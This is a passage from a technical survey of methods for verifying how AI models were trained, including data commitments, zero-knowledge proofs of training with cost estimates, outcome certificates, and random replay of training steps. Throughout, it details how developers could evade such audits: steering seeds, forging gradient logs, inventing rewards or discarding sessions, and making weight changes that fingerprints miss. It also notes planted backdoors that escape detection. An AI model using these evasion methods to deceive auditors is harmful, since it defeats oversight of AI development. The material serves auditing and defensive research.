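The remedy is to fix the data before anyone knows the seed. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, do this in their system ZKAudit. The developer publishes commitments to its training examples, public random numbers then set the batch order, and the developer proves each step using that order. The auditor and the developer could also supply the randomness together:

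1. The developer commits to its data, its training code and settings, and a secret random number.
2. The auditor publishes a random number.
3. The developer reveals its own number, and both sides hash the two numbers together with the data commitment to get the seed.
4. A public program turns the seed into the initial weights, the batch order and the dropout choices.
5. The developer trains the model and proves that every step used these choices.

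Neither side can steer the seed, because the developer fixes its number before seeing the auditor's, and the auditor chooses without seeing the developer's. If the developer dislikes the seed, it could still refuse to reveal its number in step 3, so the auditor has to treat a refusal as a failed audit.

The order of the steps also prevents an attack with made-up data. A developer who knows the current weights can construct examples whose gradients point in any direction it chooses. But here the developer must choose the examples before it knows the initial weights or the batch order, and Choi and colleagues knew of no way to construct examples that would work whatever those turned out to be.

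A public randomness beacon can supply the random values instead of the auditor. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a network of independent operators that publishes a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the value unless enough operators collude. They caution that such beacons generally can't prove a value is fresh if all the operators are corrupt, which is a reason for the auditor to contribute a number too.

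Choi and colleagues avoid outside randomness by deriving the seed from a hash of the data and a 32-bit number. The developer chooses the number, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. They argue that finding a seed that leads to particular final weights would be infeasible, which protects against the stolen-model claim. But the developer can still choose from more than four billion seeds and work out the batch order for each without training anything, and in the example above it would need to try only 20.

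Joint randomness doesn't help if the developer can secretly repeat the procedure and present the best outcome. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a related problem, in which a random value selects the items that an auditor inspects. If ten of 1,000 items are flawed and the auditor inspects 100, the auditor has a 35% chance of missing all ten. With five secret attempts, the chance of missing them in at least one rises to 88%. They propose agreeing on a name for each audit beforehand and registering the commitment with several servers, which accept only one commitment per name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. Training runs could have agreed names too, and the developer would then have to declare every restart.

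Developers also add data during a run. Choi and colleagues allow for this by drawing a new seed for each new batch of data, provided the batch is large enough that the developer can't try every possible order.

### One proof for sampling, policy and updates

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines data selection and training in one proof. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The paper uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

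Before training, the developer publishes three hashes. One fixes the starting weights. Another fixes the dataset, with each example labelled by source, licence and subject. The third fixes a manifest with the training settings and data policy, such as a limit of 600 medical examples per epoch (one pass through the data). The proof for each step shows that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared settings. Counters track how many examples of each kind the developer has used, and the proof compares them with the limits. Each step must start from the weights that the previous step produced, and the step proofs merge into a single proof.

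The developer can publish the seed, so that anyone can recompute the batches, or keep it secret and prove only that the examples belong to the dataset. Akgül and colleagues describe no safeguard against trying several secret seeds, so keeping the seed secret allows the attack from the six-example case.

The researchers fine-tuned on 200,000 pairs of English instructions and responses, and on 120,000 pairs in English and Chinese. Proving a training step on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop verified it in 181 milliseconds. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3% because the proof uses approximate arithmetic. No run exceeded a data limit. Proofs failed when the researchers tampered with the learning rate.

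There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Akgül and colleagues name neither the base model nor its size, so it is unclear what a 16.8-second step includes. They report epochs of 10,000 steps with 64 pairs per step, but the resulting 640,000 pairs would be more than three times the size of their largest dataset. Doubling the rank nearly doubled the proving time, although it would add less than 1% to the arithmetic for a matrix of the size above. The proof may therefore cover little of the frozen layers' computation, even though the gradients of the added matrices depend on it.

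The proof also takes the starting model as given and does not verify how that model was trained. The starting weights are at least public, whereas *VeriLoRA* (2025), which also proves LoRA fine-tuning, hides them from the verifier.

### What a data commitment leaves open

A limit on medical examples depends on accurate labels, and the developer writes the labels. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) note in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that proof-of-training research generally assumes somebody has authenticated the dataset. Their own analysis excludes developers who forge the data or choose it freely, but those are the developers an auditor has to worry about.

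The auditor could inspect a random sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that revealing a tenth of the items exposes at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. Inspection also finds only visible defects. An example designed to plant hidden behaviour may look ordinary, and ZKAudit does not protect against such poisoning. A text does not show whether the developer obtained it lawfully, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the run, such as a contract or a publisher's signature on the files. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that developers would have to prove separately that they retrieved and preprocessed the data correctly.

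Whether an auditor can confirm that the developer used only the committed data depends on how much of the run the auditor checks. If a proof covers every step from random initial weights to the finished model, no other examples can have entered the run. Partial checks can miss extra data. Choi and colleagues' tests, for example, may not detect a modest amount of it in a few parts of the run.

Undisclosed data can also indirectly influence a fully proven run. Suppose the developer uses the stolen model to write the training examples. The commitment would still be accurate and every training step correct. In the one-weight case, the examples all satisfy y = 3x, and honest training on them leads to a weight of 3. A large network would probably end up with different weights from the stolen ones but could still acquire many of the stolen model's capabilities.

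### Different data, nearly the same update

An auditor who recomputes a step from a training log may not learn which data the developer used. In the one-weight model, the examples (2, 6), (1, 9), (4, 6) and (8, 9) all give a gradient of −16 at w = 1. A developer could train on the first and write any of the others in the log.

This is harder with larger models, since a substitute has to match the gradient for every weight. But a close match may be enough if the auditor allows for rounding. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, built false logs that left out a chosen training example. Wherever a batch contained that example, they drew many batches from the remaining data and replaced it with the one whose gradient was closest. They produced what they considered valid logs for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10,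 a set of small colour photographs. The method failed for unusual examples.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that a careful auditor would catch most such forgeries. Forgeries that replaced whole batches produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than those of honest recomputation in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16. Forgeries were hardest to detect when they replaced one example in a batch of 100 and used bfloat16, where the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. An auditor who can demand bit-for-bit agreement would catch these too, since existing forgery methods don't produce exact matches.

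Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several kinds of model, only a tiny share of all possible examples match a given gradient. They expect forged examples to look unusual enough for statistical tests to flag. However, a forger searches for matches rather than relying on chance, so the rarity of matches is only a partial defence.

A log that a developer assembles after training is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use a particular text. Committing to the data and drawing the seed before training makes forgery much harder, because Kong and colleagues' method relies on trying many batches for each step, and the seed determines a single batch.

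### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, sometimes with tools such as web search. A grader scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the training data therefore don't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't commit to them then. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

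The developer can still commit to the tasks, the grading programs and the software that runs the tools. It could also commit to the new weights after every update, before a fresh seed determines the next tasks and the random choices in the model's answers. The auditor could then recompute part of the data:

| Part of the data | Can the auditor recompute it? |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes, from the seed and the committed list |
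| The model's answers | Yes, from the seed and the committed weights, if the arithmetic is reproducible |
| Scores from a fixed program | Yes |
| Scores from another model | Only if the developer has committed to that model's weights |
| Scores from people | No, only log and sign |
| Tool results in a closed test environment | Yes, if its software is committed and its random choices come from the seed |
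| Results from live websites | No, only log and sign |
| Crashes and timeouts | No, only log and sign |

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested the closed-environment case on two small control tasks. Each log entry included a hash of the previous one, so that later changes could be detected. Replaying the recorded actions from the environments' seeds reproduced the recorded results exactly. Liu stresses that a replay doesn't recover the model's weights or show that whoever kept the log was honest. Liu did not test replay on different hardware.

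False scores are especially dangerous because they directly affect the update. In REINFORCE, the basic method Liu used, each action's contribution to the update is multiplied by the rewards that followed it, minus a baseline. A developer who can invent scores can therefore strengthen, cancel or reverse an update without changing the model's answers.

Discarding sessions has a similar effect. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains a model to analyse data, leaves a session out of the update if the model runs out of turns or if all its tool calls fail. The auditor can use the log to check that such rules were followed. But if the developer can also dismiss sessions as crashes, it can keep only the sessions that move the weights in the direction it wants, much as if it had picked the seed after seeing the results. An auditor could at least require an entry for every task the seed selects and look for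 suspicious patterns among the crashes.

Developers already keep detailed logs for their own purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends recording what the model wrote, which tools it called, what they returned and how each part of the score came about. A model that exploits a flaw in the grader gets a higher score, so developers can't detect the problem from the score alone. For *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers checked logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments every one to three days.

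Signing a log entry shows who vouched for it and that nobody has changed it since. The developer's signature is little help if the developer is the suspect. A signature from the search engine or an outside grading firm is better evidence, because a false entry would require that company's cooperation. The finished model is unlikely to reveal what is missing from the log. Tasks that the model could already do well cause only weak updates and, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out, are less likely to leave a detectable trace.

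## What proofs cost at the size of real training runs

A proof of every step would mean the auditor need not trust a log, but producing one takes the prover a lot of work. Several research groups have timed such proofs on small models, and their figures allow a rough estimate for a large run.

### From logistic regression to small image networks

Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved the training of a logistic regression, a one-layer model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The model had about 1,000 weights and was trained on 262,144 records. In a comparison of several systems, Liang and colleagues list 3,690 seconds for preparation, 600 for generating the proof and 30 for verifying it, with a proof size of 350 MB. Without a proof, one pass over those records takes about a billion operations, or roughly a second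 on a laptop.

zkDL appeared the same year and handled a model 10,000 times larger. Sun and colleagues trained an eight-layer network with just over 10 million weights on CIFAR-10, in batches of 64 pictures. A graphics chip needed less than a second of proving time per step. This speed comes from stacking many steps into one table. The prover has to keep the values of all the stacked steps at hand, however, so it cannot treat a long run this way.

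Kaizen proved training steps of VGG-11, an image network with about 10 million weights, in batches of 16. The February 2024 preprint of the Kaizen paper, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, reports 22 minutes per step, with a 1.36 MB proof that takes 103 milliseconds to verify. Later papers, including *Verde*, instead cite about 15 minutes, the figure from the version published at a computer security conference later that year. For that version, Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds per step and a 1.63 MB proof that takes 130 milliseconds to verify. They also list 218 seconds for committing to the weights.

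Tan and colleagues estimate that, at this speed, proving even a modest run of 150 passes over the data for VGG-11 would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The training itself takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, which an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, could do in under half a minute at top speed.

### How the proof stays small

Kaizen is much slower than zkDL, but it uses recursion to keep its single proof short. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so another proof can show that the check was done correctly.

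In the one-weight model, training moves w from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.28 and 2.568. The first proof shows that a correct step leads from 1 to 1.8. The second shows that a correct step leads from 1.8 to 2.28 and that the verifier's program accepts the first proof. The third shows that a correct step leads from 2.28 to 2.568 and that the program accepts the second proof. An auditor who checks only the third proof therefore confirms all three steps. Each proof covers one training step and one run of the verifier's program, so its size doesn't grow with the number of steps. The developer doesn't need to fix that number in advance.

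Recursion is only practical if the verifier's program is short, because the prover has to prove that program again at every step. Kaizen's prover can combine commitments instead of checking each one separately inside the next proof. According to the preprint, this made proving 43 times faster than general-purpose recursion and cut memory use by a factor of at least 224. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended recursive proofs to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights each time.

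### Proving a fine-tuning step

The largest models for which anyone has proved a training step have around 13 billion weights, and the training was LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed VeriLoRA on an A100 with 80 GB of memory:

| Model | Text length (tokens) | Proving one step | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
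| 7 billion weights | 64 | 38 s | 11.6 s |
| 7 billion weights | 512 | 76 s | 17.7 s |
| 7 billion weights | 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s |
| 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s |

For the 7-billion-weight model, Xia and colleagues report that proving takes 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the plain step. The upper figure implies a plain step of 23 milliseconds at 2,048 tokens, which seems too short. LoRA takes about four operations per weight per token (it skips the gradients of the frozen weights), or 5.7 × 10¹³ operations in total, and an A100 needs at least 180 milliseconds to do them. The plain step they timed was therefore probably incomplete. Measured against a full step at the chip's top speed, the slowdown is about 1,400, close to the factor of 1,000 that VeriLoRA's developers reported. But if the proof also covered only part of the model, 11,100 would be closer to the true slowdown.

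Verification is also slow. An auditor with the weights and data could repeat the 2,048-token step in a fraction of a second, but checking the proof takes 40 seconds. The proof does, however, keep the weights and data secret. VeriLoRA proves steps one at a time, so without recursion an auditor would have to check a separate proof for every step.

Proving is slow partly because proof systems of this kind turn each number into a field element about 256 bits long, and multiplying two of those takes many ordinary integer operations. The circuits that make AI chips fast at 16-bit matrix multiplication go mostly unused. The prover must also commit to every intermediate value of the step, then prove individual values of what it committed to. In the measurements for the 7-billion-weight model, this took about 11.5 seconds for the frozen weights at any text length. For the intermediate values, it took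 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048.

Ordinary training updates all the weights, so the prover would need a new commitment to the whole model after each step. Liang and colleagues measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights for such commitments, or about 15 minutes for 7 billion. That is more than three times as long as the 253-second proof of one 2,048-token step. But large runs process millions of tokens per step, and commitment time doesn't rise with the number of tokens, so the commitment would be a small share of their total proving time.

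### Scaling up to a frontier run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is one of the largest models with a published amount of training compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. Large runs achieve roughly 40% of that, so the training would take about 67 days.

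To apply the measured proving speeds to this run, the calculation below

- counts the operations in one proved step and divides by the proving time;
- divides the top speed of the machine by the result, which gives the slowdown;
- assumes that the same 16,384 chips do the proving, perfectly in parallel and with the same slowdown.

The count for zkDL uses six operations per weight per picture, which is right if every layer is fully connected. That would be too low for VGG-11, which applies each weight at many positions in a picture. A forward pass on one 32 × 32 pixel picture takes about 150 million multiplications, so a step on 16 pictures takes 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. The top speeds are 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an A100 and, for Kaizen, an assumed 10¹² for a server processor.

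The last row of the table is a proof of text generation, included to show how fast the best provers have become. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that proves 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model. At two operations per weight per token, that is 3.3 × 10¹² operations per second.

| System | What it proves | Operations proved per second | Slowdown | Time to prove the Llama run |
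|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training step, 10 million weights | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 60,000 | 4,400 years |
| zkDL | Training step, 10 million weights | at least 3.8 × 10⁹ | up to 81,000 | up to 6,000 years |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA step, 7 billion weights | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 1,400 | 100 years |
| Attestable | Forward pass only, 31 billion weights | 3.3 × 10¹² | 300 | 22 years |

With Xia and colleagues' own factor of 11,100, the estimate based on VeriLoRA would be about 2,000 years. Baker and colleagues put the overhead of a full proof at around 500,000 times the training, which would mean 92,000 years. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, a plausible size for the largest runs of 2026, every figure would be 26 times higher on the same chips, so even the 22-year estimate would become almost 600 years.

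Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run like Llama's costs $60 million to $120 million. If the run cost $100 million and the prover paid the same price for chip time, the proof would cost about $12 billion at Attestable's speed, $56 billion at VeriLoRA's and $3 trillion at zkDL's.

These are rough estimates, and the slowdown would not stay constant as models grow. Going from 7 to 13 billion weights raised the number of operations in a LoRA step by 86% but VeriLoRA's proving time by only 29%. Wider layers do more multiplications for each intermediate value, and the intermediate values account for much of the proving time. This suggests that the 100-year figure is too high. But none of the estimates includes storing the intermediate values of a whole run or merging the proofs. The table omits Akgül and colleagues' fine-tuning proofs because the size of their model is unknown.

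### More chips and better chips

Training steps have to run in order, but once the developer has committed to the weights before and after each step, different machines can prove different steps at the same time. With enough chips, the proof could be ready soon after training ends, though the total computation would be the same. Finishing that quickly would take about 9 million H100s for the Llama run at VeriLoRA's speed, or about 2 million at Attestable's.

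Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty hardware designs for proof systems. Some speed up individual operations by a factor of 1,000 or more compared with an ordinary processor, but the speedup for a complete proof is usually much smaller. One design, Chimera, made sum-check almost 8 times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because committing to the data then took most of the time. In VeriLoRA's longest 7-billion-weight test, proving values of committed data took 26% of the time, so reducing that time to zero would speed up the proof by a factor of 1.35.

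Software changes can also bring little speedup. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's forward pass, but the proving time for one layer only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes saved a second or two and others added as much.

Using the idle matrix circuits could speed up proofs more. TensorZKP does finite-field arithmetic on them, and its developers report a 36-fold speed-up over other graphics-chip provers. The same speed-up would cut VeriLoRA's 100 years to about three, and the proof would then cost about 15 times as much as the training. That gain is very uncertain, since TensorZKP's developers did not test it on a neural network. Only three of the twenty designs come with such a test, and all three used convolutional networks.

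Training directly in integers would also help, because the prover would no longer have to convert the model and recompute it. Those steps took 16% of VeriLoRA's proving time in the same test and up to 44% of zkLLM's. Xia and colleagues consider integer formats promising for running models but leave open whether training in them would remain accurate.

Memory also limits what a single chip can prove. The 13-billion-weight step at 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 GB, more than the smaller A100 has. For 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB in total during one step and fits on a chip only because it processes the layers one after another.

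Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it is enough for the developer to commit to intermediate values during training and later prove only randomly chosen entries from randomly chosen steps, rather than the whole run. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of the proofs. They haven't built the system, and sampling gives a weaker guarantee than proving every step.

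### Checking the result instead of the run

Some kinds of trained model contain enough evidence of how the algorithm produced them. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees that sort examples by questions such as "is the income above 30,000?". At every branch, it picks the question that improves the predictions most.

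ZKBoost gives a full proof of training without replaying the training. Replaying it would require searching for the best question at each branch and building the trees in order. ZKBoost instead starts from the finished trees, sorts all the examples through them, and checks that each question was the best available. It can check the trees in parallel. Because the training algorithm is deterministic, the check passes if and only if running the algorithm on the committed data produces exactly these trees.

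A neural network's weights don't record how it was trained, because they are the sum of thousands of small updates, and many different series of updates lead to the same sum. Proofs about the finished weights can still establish something useful about the model, with a small fraction of the computation needed to prove the training run.

### Losses with a single optimum

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan et al., 2025) gives a way to prove that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. The size of the statement being proved doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The proof still requires going through the data to compute the gradient, but only at the final weights.

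This works for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. To turn a small gradient into a small distance, the bowl also has to curve upwards at some minimum rate μ in every direction. If w* is the lowest point, then

distance from w to w* ≤ (size of the gradient at w) / μ.

In the one-weight model, the loss (6 − 2w)² has μ = 8. After four steps, w is 2.7408 and the gradient is −2.0736, so w is at most 2.0736/8 = 0.2592 from the optimum. The optimum is 3, so the bound equals the actual distance.

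Such a proof guards better than a full proof of training against a developer who picks a favourable order for the examples. The developer who did this with six examples ended at w = 2.57, and a full proof would pass because every step was correct. But the optimum for all six examples is 2, and their average gradient at 2.57 is 4.56, which bounds the weight's distance from the optimum at 0.57. An auditor who required a distance of at most 0.1 would reject it. One reason Tan and co-authors gave for their approach was that a developer can bias a model through the choice of seed.

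Logistic regression meets the conditions if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, but neural networks don't. Adding a second weight to the one-weight model makes its prediction w₂·w₁·x and its loss on the same example (6 − 2w₁w₂)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0 both gradients are zero, although the loss is 36. There is also no single optimum to be close to, since (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 1.5) all fit perfectly.

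### Loss on text the auditor picks

For language models, Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT (October 2026) measures performance instead of distance from an optimum. The auditor chooses a measure, normally the loss in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test text, so it can't tune the model to that text. The developer then proves the committed model's loss on the text.

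On a 40 GB A100, with 512 tokens of text, the costs were:

| Model size | Committing to the weights | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 138–206 s | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |
| 13 billion weights | about 124–142 s per billion weights | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

The proofs for the smaller models were 17 to 20 MiB. Softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the proving time. The developer computes the commitment to the weights once and can reuse it in later audits.

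Liang and colleagues estimated proof times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and adding up the results according to how often each model uses each operation. For some nonlinear operations, they interpolated between measured sizes. They did not time a complete proof of a working model, and their totals leave out any work outside the main operations, so a finished system would probably take longer.

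A text of 512 tokens is also a small sample. To measure the loss on 100,000 tokens, an auditor would need about 195 such texts, which would take nearly three hours to prove at 50 seconds each. That is still a tiny fraction of the time a full proof of training would take. The differences in loss that matter can be fairly large. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99.

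The auditor can use the same method with a different measure to compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or to test whether the model has memorised a particular passage. Perplexity can be calculated directly from the loss, so the method would also suit a rule that limits a model's perplexity.

Tan and colleagues' 2026 certificate records a model's sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data. The certificate applies a short series of small weight changes, each based on a small batch of training data, and records the sharpness after each one. In tests it flagged overfitted models and models with hidden backdoors that had passed an ordinary accuracy test. For VGG-11 the proof took 88.87 minutes, about 1/80,000 of the estimated time for proving the training itself.

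### A copied model passes

The developer who stole the weight 3 and claims to have trained it could produce all three proofs. The gradient at that weight is zero, so a proof of optimum vicinity would succeed with a distance of zero. The loss is also zero. The sharpness is the same as it would be for the rightful owner, because it depends only on the weights, the data and the changes applied. The proofs would be sound, because what they prove about the weight is true, but they wouldn't show where it came from.

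The same goes for a stolen language model. The thief commits to the copied weights, receives the auditor's text and proves a loss as good as the original's. zkLLMPoT doesn't require the thief to supply any training data. Its zero-knowledge property also makes the theft harder to detect, because the auditor can't compare the weights with those of other models. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate shouldn't be read as a guarantee of provenance.

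Outcome proofs also don't show how much computation a run took. A low loss is good evidence that somebody trained the model at length, but that could have been another company, and the developer could have used ten times the compute it declared. The number of weights doesn't reliably show the amount of computation either. Xia and colleagues point to an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture and size but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and a proof that the large model ran correctly still passes.

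## Re-running a random sample of steps

An auditor who wants evidence about the run itself but can't wait decades for a proof can repeat part of the training. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also records the code, the settings and the examples in each batch, and commits to the whole record. The auditor then picks some steps at random, loads the weights from before each one, repeats the computation and compares the result with the developer's. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the step itself, whereas VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,400 times as much.

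In the earlier example of the one-weight model, a developer invented gradients to get from w = 1 to the stolen weight 3 in four steps. Repeating any of these steps would expose the fraud. For example, the first step should lead to 1.8, but the developer recorded 1.5.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose a run contains k false steps and the auditor checks each step with probability p. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so the auditor catches at least one with probability

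1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, the auditor has about a 99% chance of catching a developer who faked 500 steps, or 1% of a 50,000-step run. The chance falls to 63% for 100 false steps, just under 10% for ten, and 1% for one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the run.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate how many segments of a run an auditor has to check to detect that a given share of them is fake. For a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fake, the auditor has to check 29 segments. By the same formula, a run that is 1% fake requires 299. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, so an auditor has to repeat a smaller share of a longer run.

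They tested this on networks with up to 500,000 weights, checking ten segments per run. When a tenth of the run was fake, 31% to 49% of runs passed, depending on the type of network, while the formula predicts at most 35%. When half was fake, none passed. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to use gradient statistics reported by the trainer to spot fakes without re-running any steps. This worked little better than chance, because made-up entries can have the same statistics as real ones.

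A single false step can change every weight in the model. Baker and colleagues warn that random sampling is unlikely to find discrepancies confined to a few transition points. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a trainer who tampered with only one segment, for example to plant hidden behaviour, would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

Even these odds depend on two precautions. First, the draw must stay secret until the developer has committed to the whole run. If it is revealed partway through, the developer can fake everything after the last chosen segment. Second, each segment must start from the weights the previous one ended with, and the last must end with the model in question. Otherwise the developer could show segments of one run and deliver the model from another.

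### Proof-of-learning and proof of training data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed settling disputes over who trained a model by re-running parts of the training. The trainer records checkpoints, batch contents, data signatures and settings. The verifier first checks that the initial weights either look random or come with a proof of their own. It then repeats the parts of each epoch where the weights changed most, and accepts results that match the record within a tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, so errors in a made-up record should be easiest to detect there.

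The trainer can keep its data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, but repeated checks soon reveal much of the data. If the verifier re-runs a random tenth of every epoch, it will have seen about 65% of the examples after ten epochs.

Jia and colleagues wanted forging a record to take at least as much work as training the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that later research showed false records can pass the check with less work. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, doubt that anyone can design an efficient scheme with provable security until the theory of deep learning improves, so they aim to make cheating unprofitable. In their scheme, the trainer has to use assigned random seeds, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen stages. For a run of E epochs, the verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of E, or not at all if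 the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as its reward. This may deter a contractor who wants to be paid, but probably not a government that wants to hide a military model.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 proof of training data has the stricter aim of preventing even a developer willing to spend far more than the cost of training from passing off false data as the data behind a model. Seeds that depend on the data provide part of the protection. Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little compute and that an auditor can apply to every stretch of a run. Language models temporarily overfit to the data they were just trained on, so right after a stretch of training, the model should predict that stretch's examples unusually well compared with texts it was never trained on.

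They tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the examples took about 1.3% of the computation used for training. The test detected checkpoints that did not come from training, and stretches of training in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

The test can't reveal undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to try, but repeating a stretch of training can. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a stretch of training on ordinary text, the repeated weights differed noticeably from the recorded ones. Unusually large weight changes helped show which stretches to repeat. But the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted behaviour, which may involve only a few examples. Reuel and colleagues list verifying that a model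 was *not* trained on particular data as an open problem.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the developer's own chips do the re-running. A small attestation program runs alongside the training, records every step and occasionally orders a replay. The auditor checks only the finished record. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state (the running averages and other values that the update rule carries forward) and hashes of the batch.
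2. The chips carry out the step, and the program records the fingerprint and hash of the result.
3. A hash of these entries and the previous record produces a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. In most of the tests, the probability was 1%.
4. For a replay, the chips repeat the step from the saved state, using the declared update rule. The program compares the fingerprints, the complete optimizer states and one randomly chosen weight.
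5. The program signs the record and adds it to the chain.

The draw depends on the recorded result, so the developer has to finish a step before learning whether it will be replayed. Replaying on the same chips avoids most of the rounding differences between machines.

Every record contains a hash of the one before, so if somebody alters record 100, its hash no longer matches the one in record 101. Each signing key works for only one record. The program hashes the current key to get the next one, and nobody can reverse the hash, so a thief who obtains a key can't sign new versions of earlier records.

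The program hashes the data with an ordinary cryptographic hash, which fixes the contents of the batch, and a rolling hash, which makes it possible to search for particular passages. The rolling hash treats each short window of tokens as the coefficients of a polynomial and records its value at a fixed point, modulo a prime. With the point 3 and the prime 11, the tokens 2, 1, 1 give 2·9 + 1·3 + 1 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. If the next token is 4, the window becomes 1, 1, 4 and gives 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

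An auditor can hash a suspect passage and search for that hash in the record of the whole run. If the record is accurate and the hash is missing, the run did not include that passage. This partly answers Reuel and colleagues' open problem, but only for exact wording, since a paraphrase has a different hash. Anyone with the record can also use this method to test guesses about the developer's data.

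For the optimizer state, the program combines all the values using fresh random multipliers. One round misses a change at most half the time, so 40 rounds all miss it with probability below one in a trillion.

### A linear fingerprint for the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program computes a fingerprint by multiplying each row of every weight matrix by a few fixed vectors. These vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. For a row with the weights (3, 1) and a single vector (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. Changing the 3 to a 4 raises it to 3.2, but changing the row to (7, −2) leaves it at 2.6.

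One vector therefore detects any change to a single weight but can miss a change to two. With l random vectors, a change must involve at least l + 1 weights in the same row to leave the fingerprint the same. Liu and Sharma prove this from the fact that any l columns of such a random matrix are linearly independent with probability 1.

The fingerprint is a weighted sum, like VFL's check on the server's totals, but it is used to show that each step started from the weights the previous step produced and that the final model belongs to this run. Only the replays test whether a step was computed correctly. The fingerprint can't show this, because the gradient is not a linear function of the weights and the data. The vectors are also public, unlike VFL's points.

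### What the soundness theorem covers

Liu and Sharma prove that a record with k false steps passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is an upper limit on the chance that one false step goes undetected. If a false step changes the fingerprint or the optimizer state, any replay exposes it, so it goes undetected only if it isn't replayed, which has probability 1 − p. Substituting 1 − p for ε gives the sampling formula again. At p = 1%, the chance of catching a record with 500 false steps is 99%.

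The guarantee is much weaker for a change to the weights that affects neither. Only the comparison of one random weight can then detect it, with probability p times the share of weights that changed. With 21 vectors, a hidden change might involve as few as 22 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it would be about one in nine billion per step. The theorem's ε has to allow for this worst case, so on its own the theorem guarantees almost nothing against such changes.

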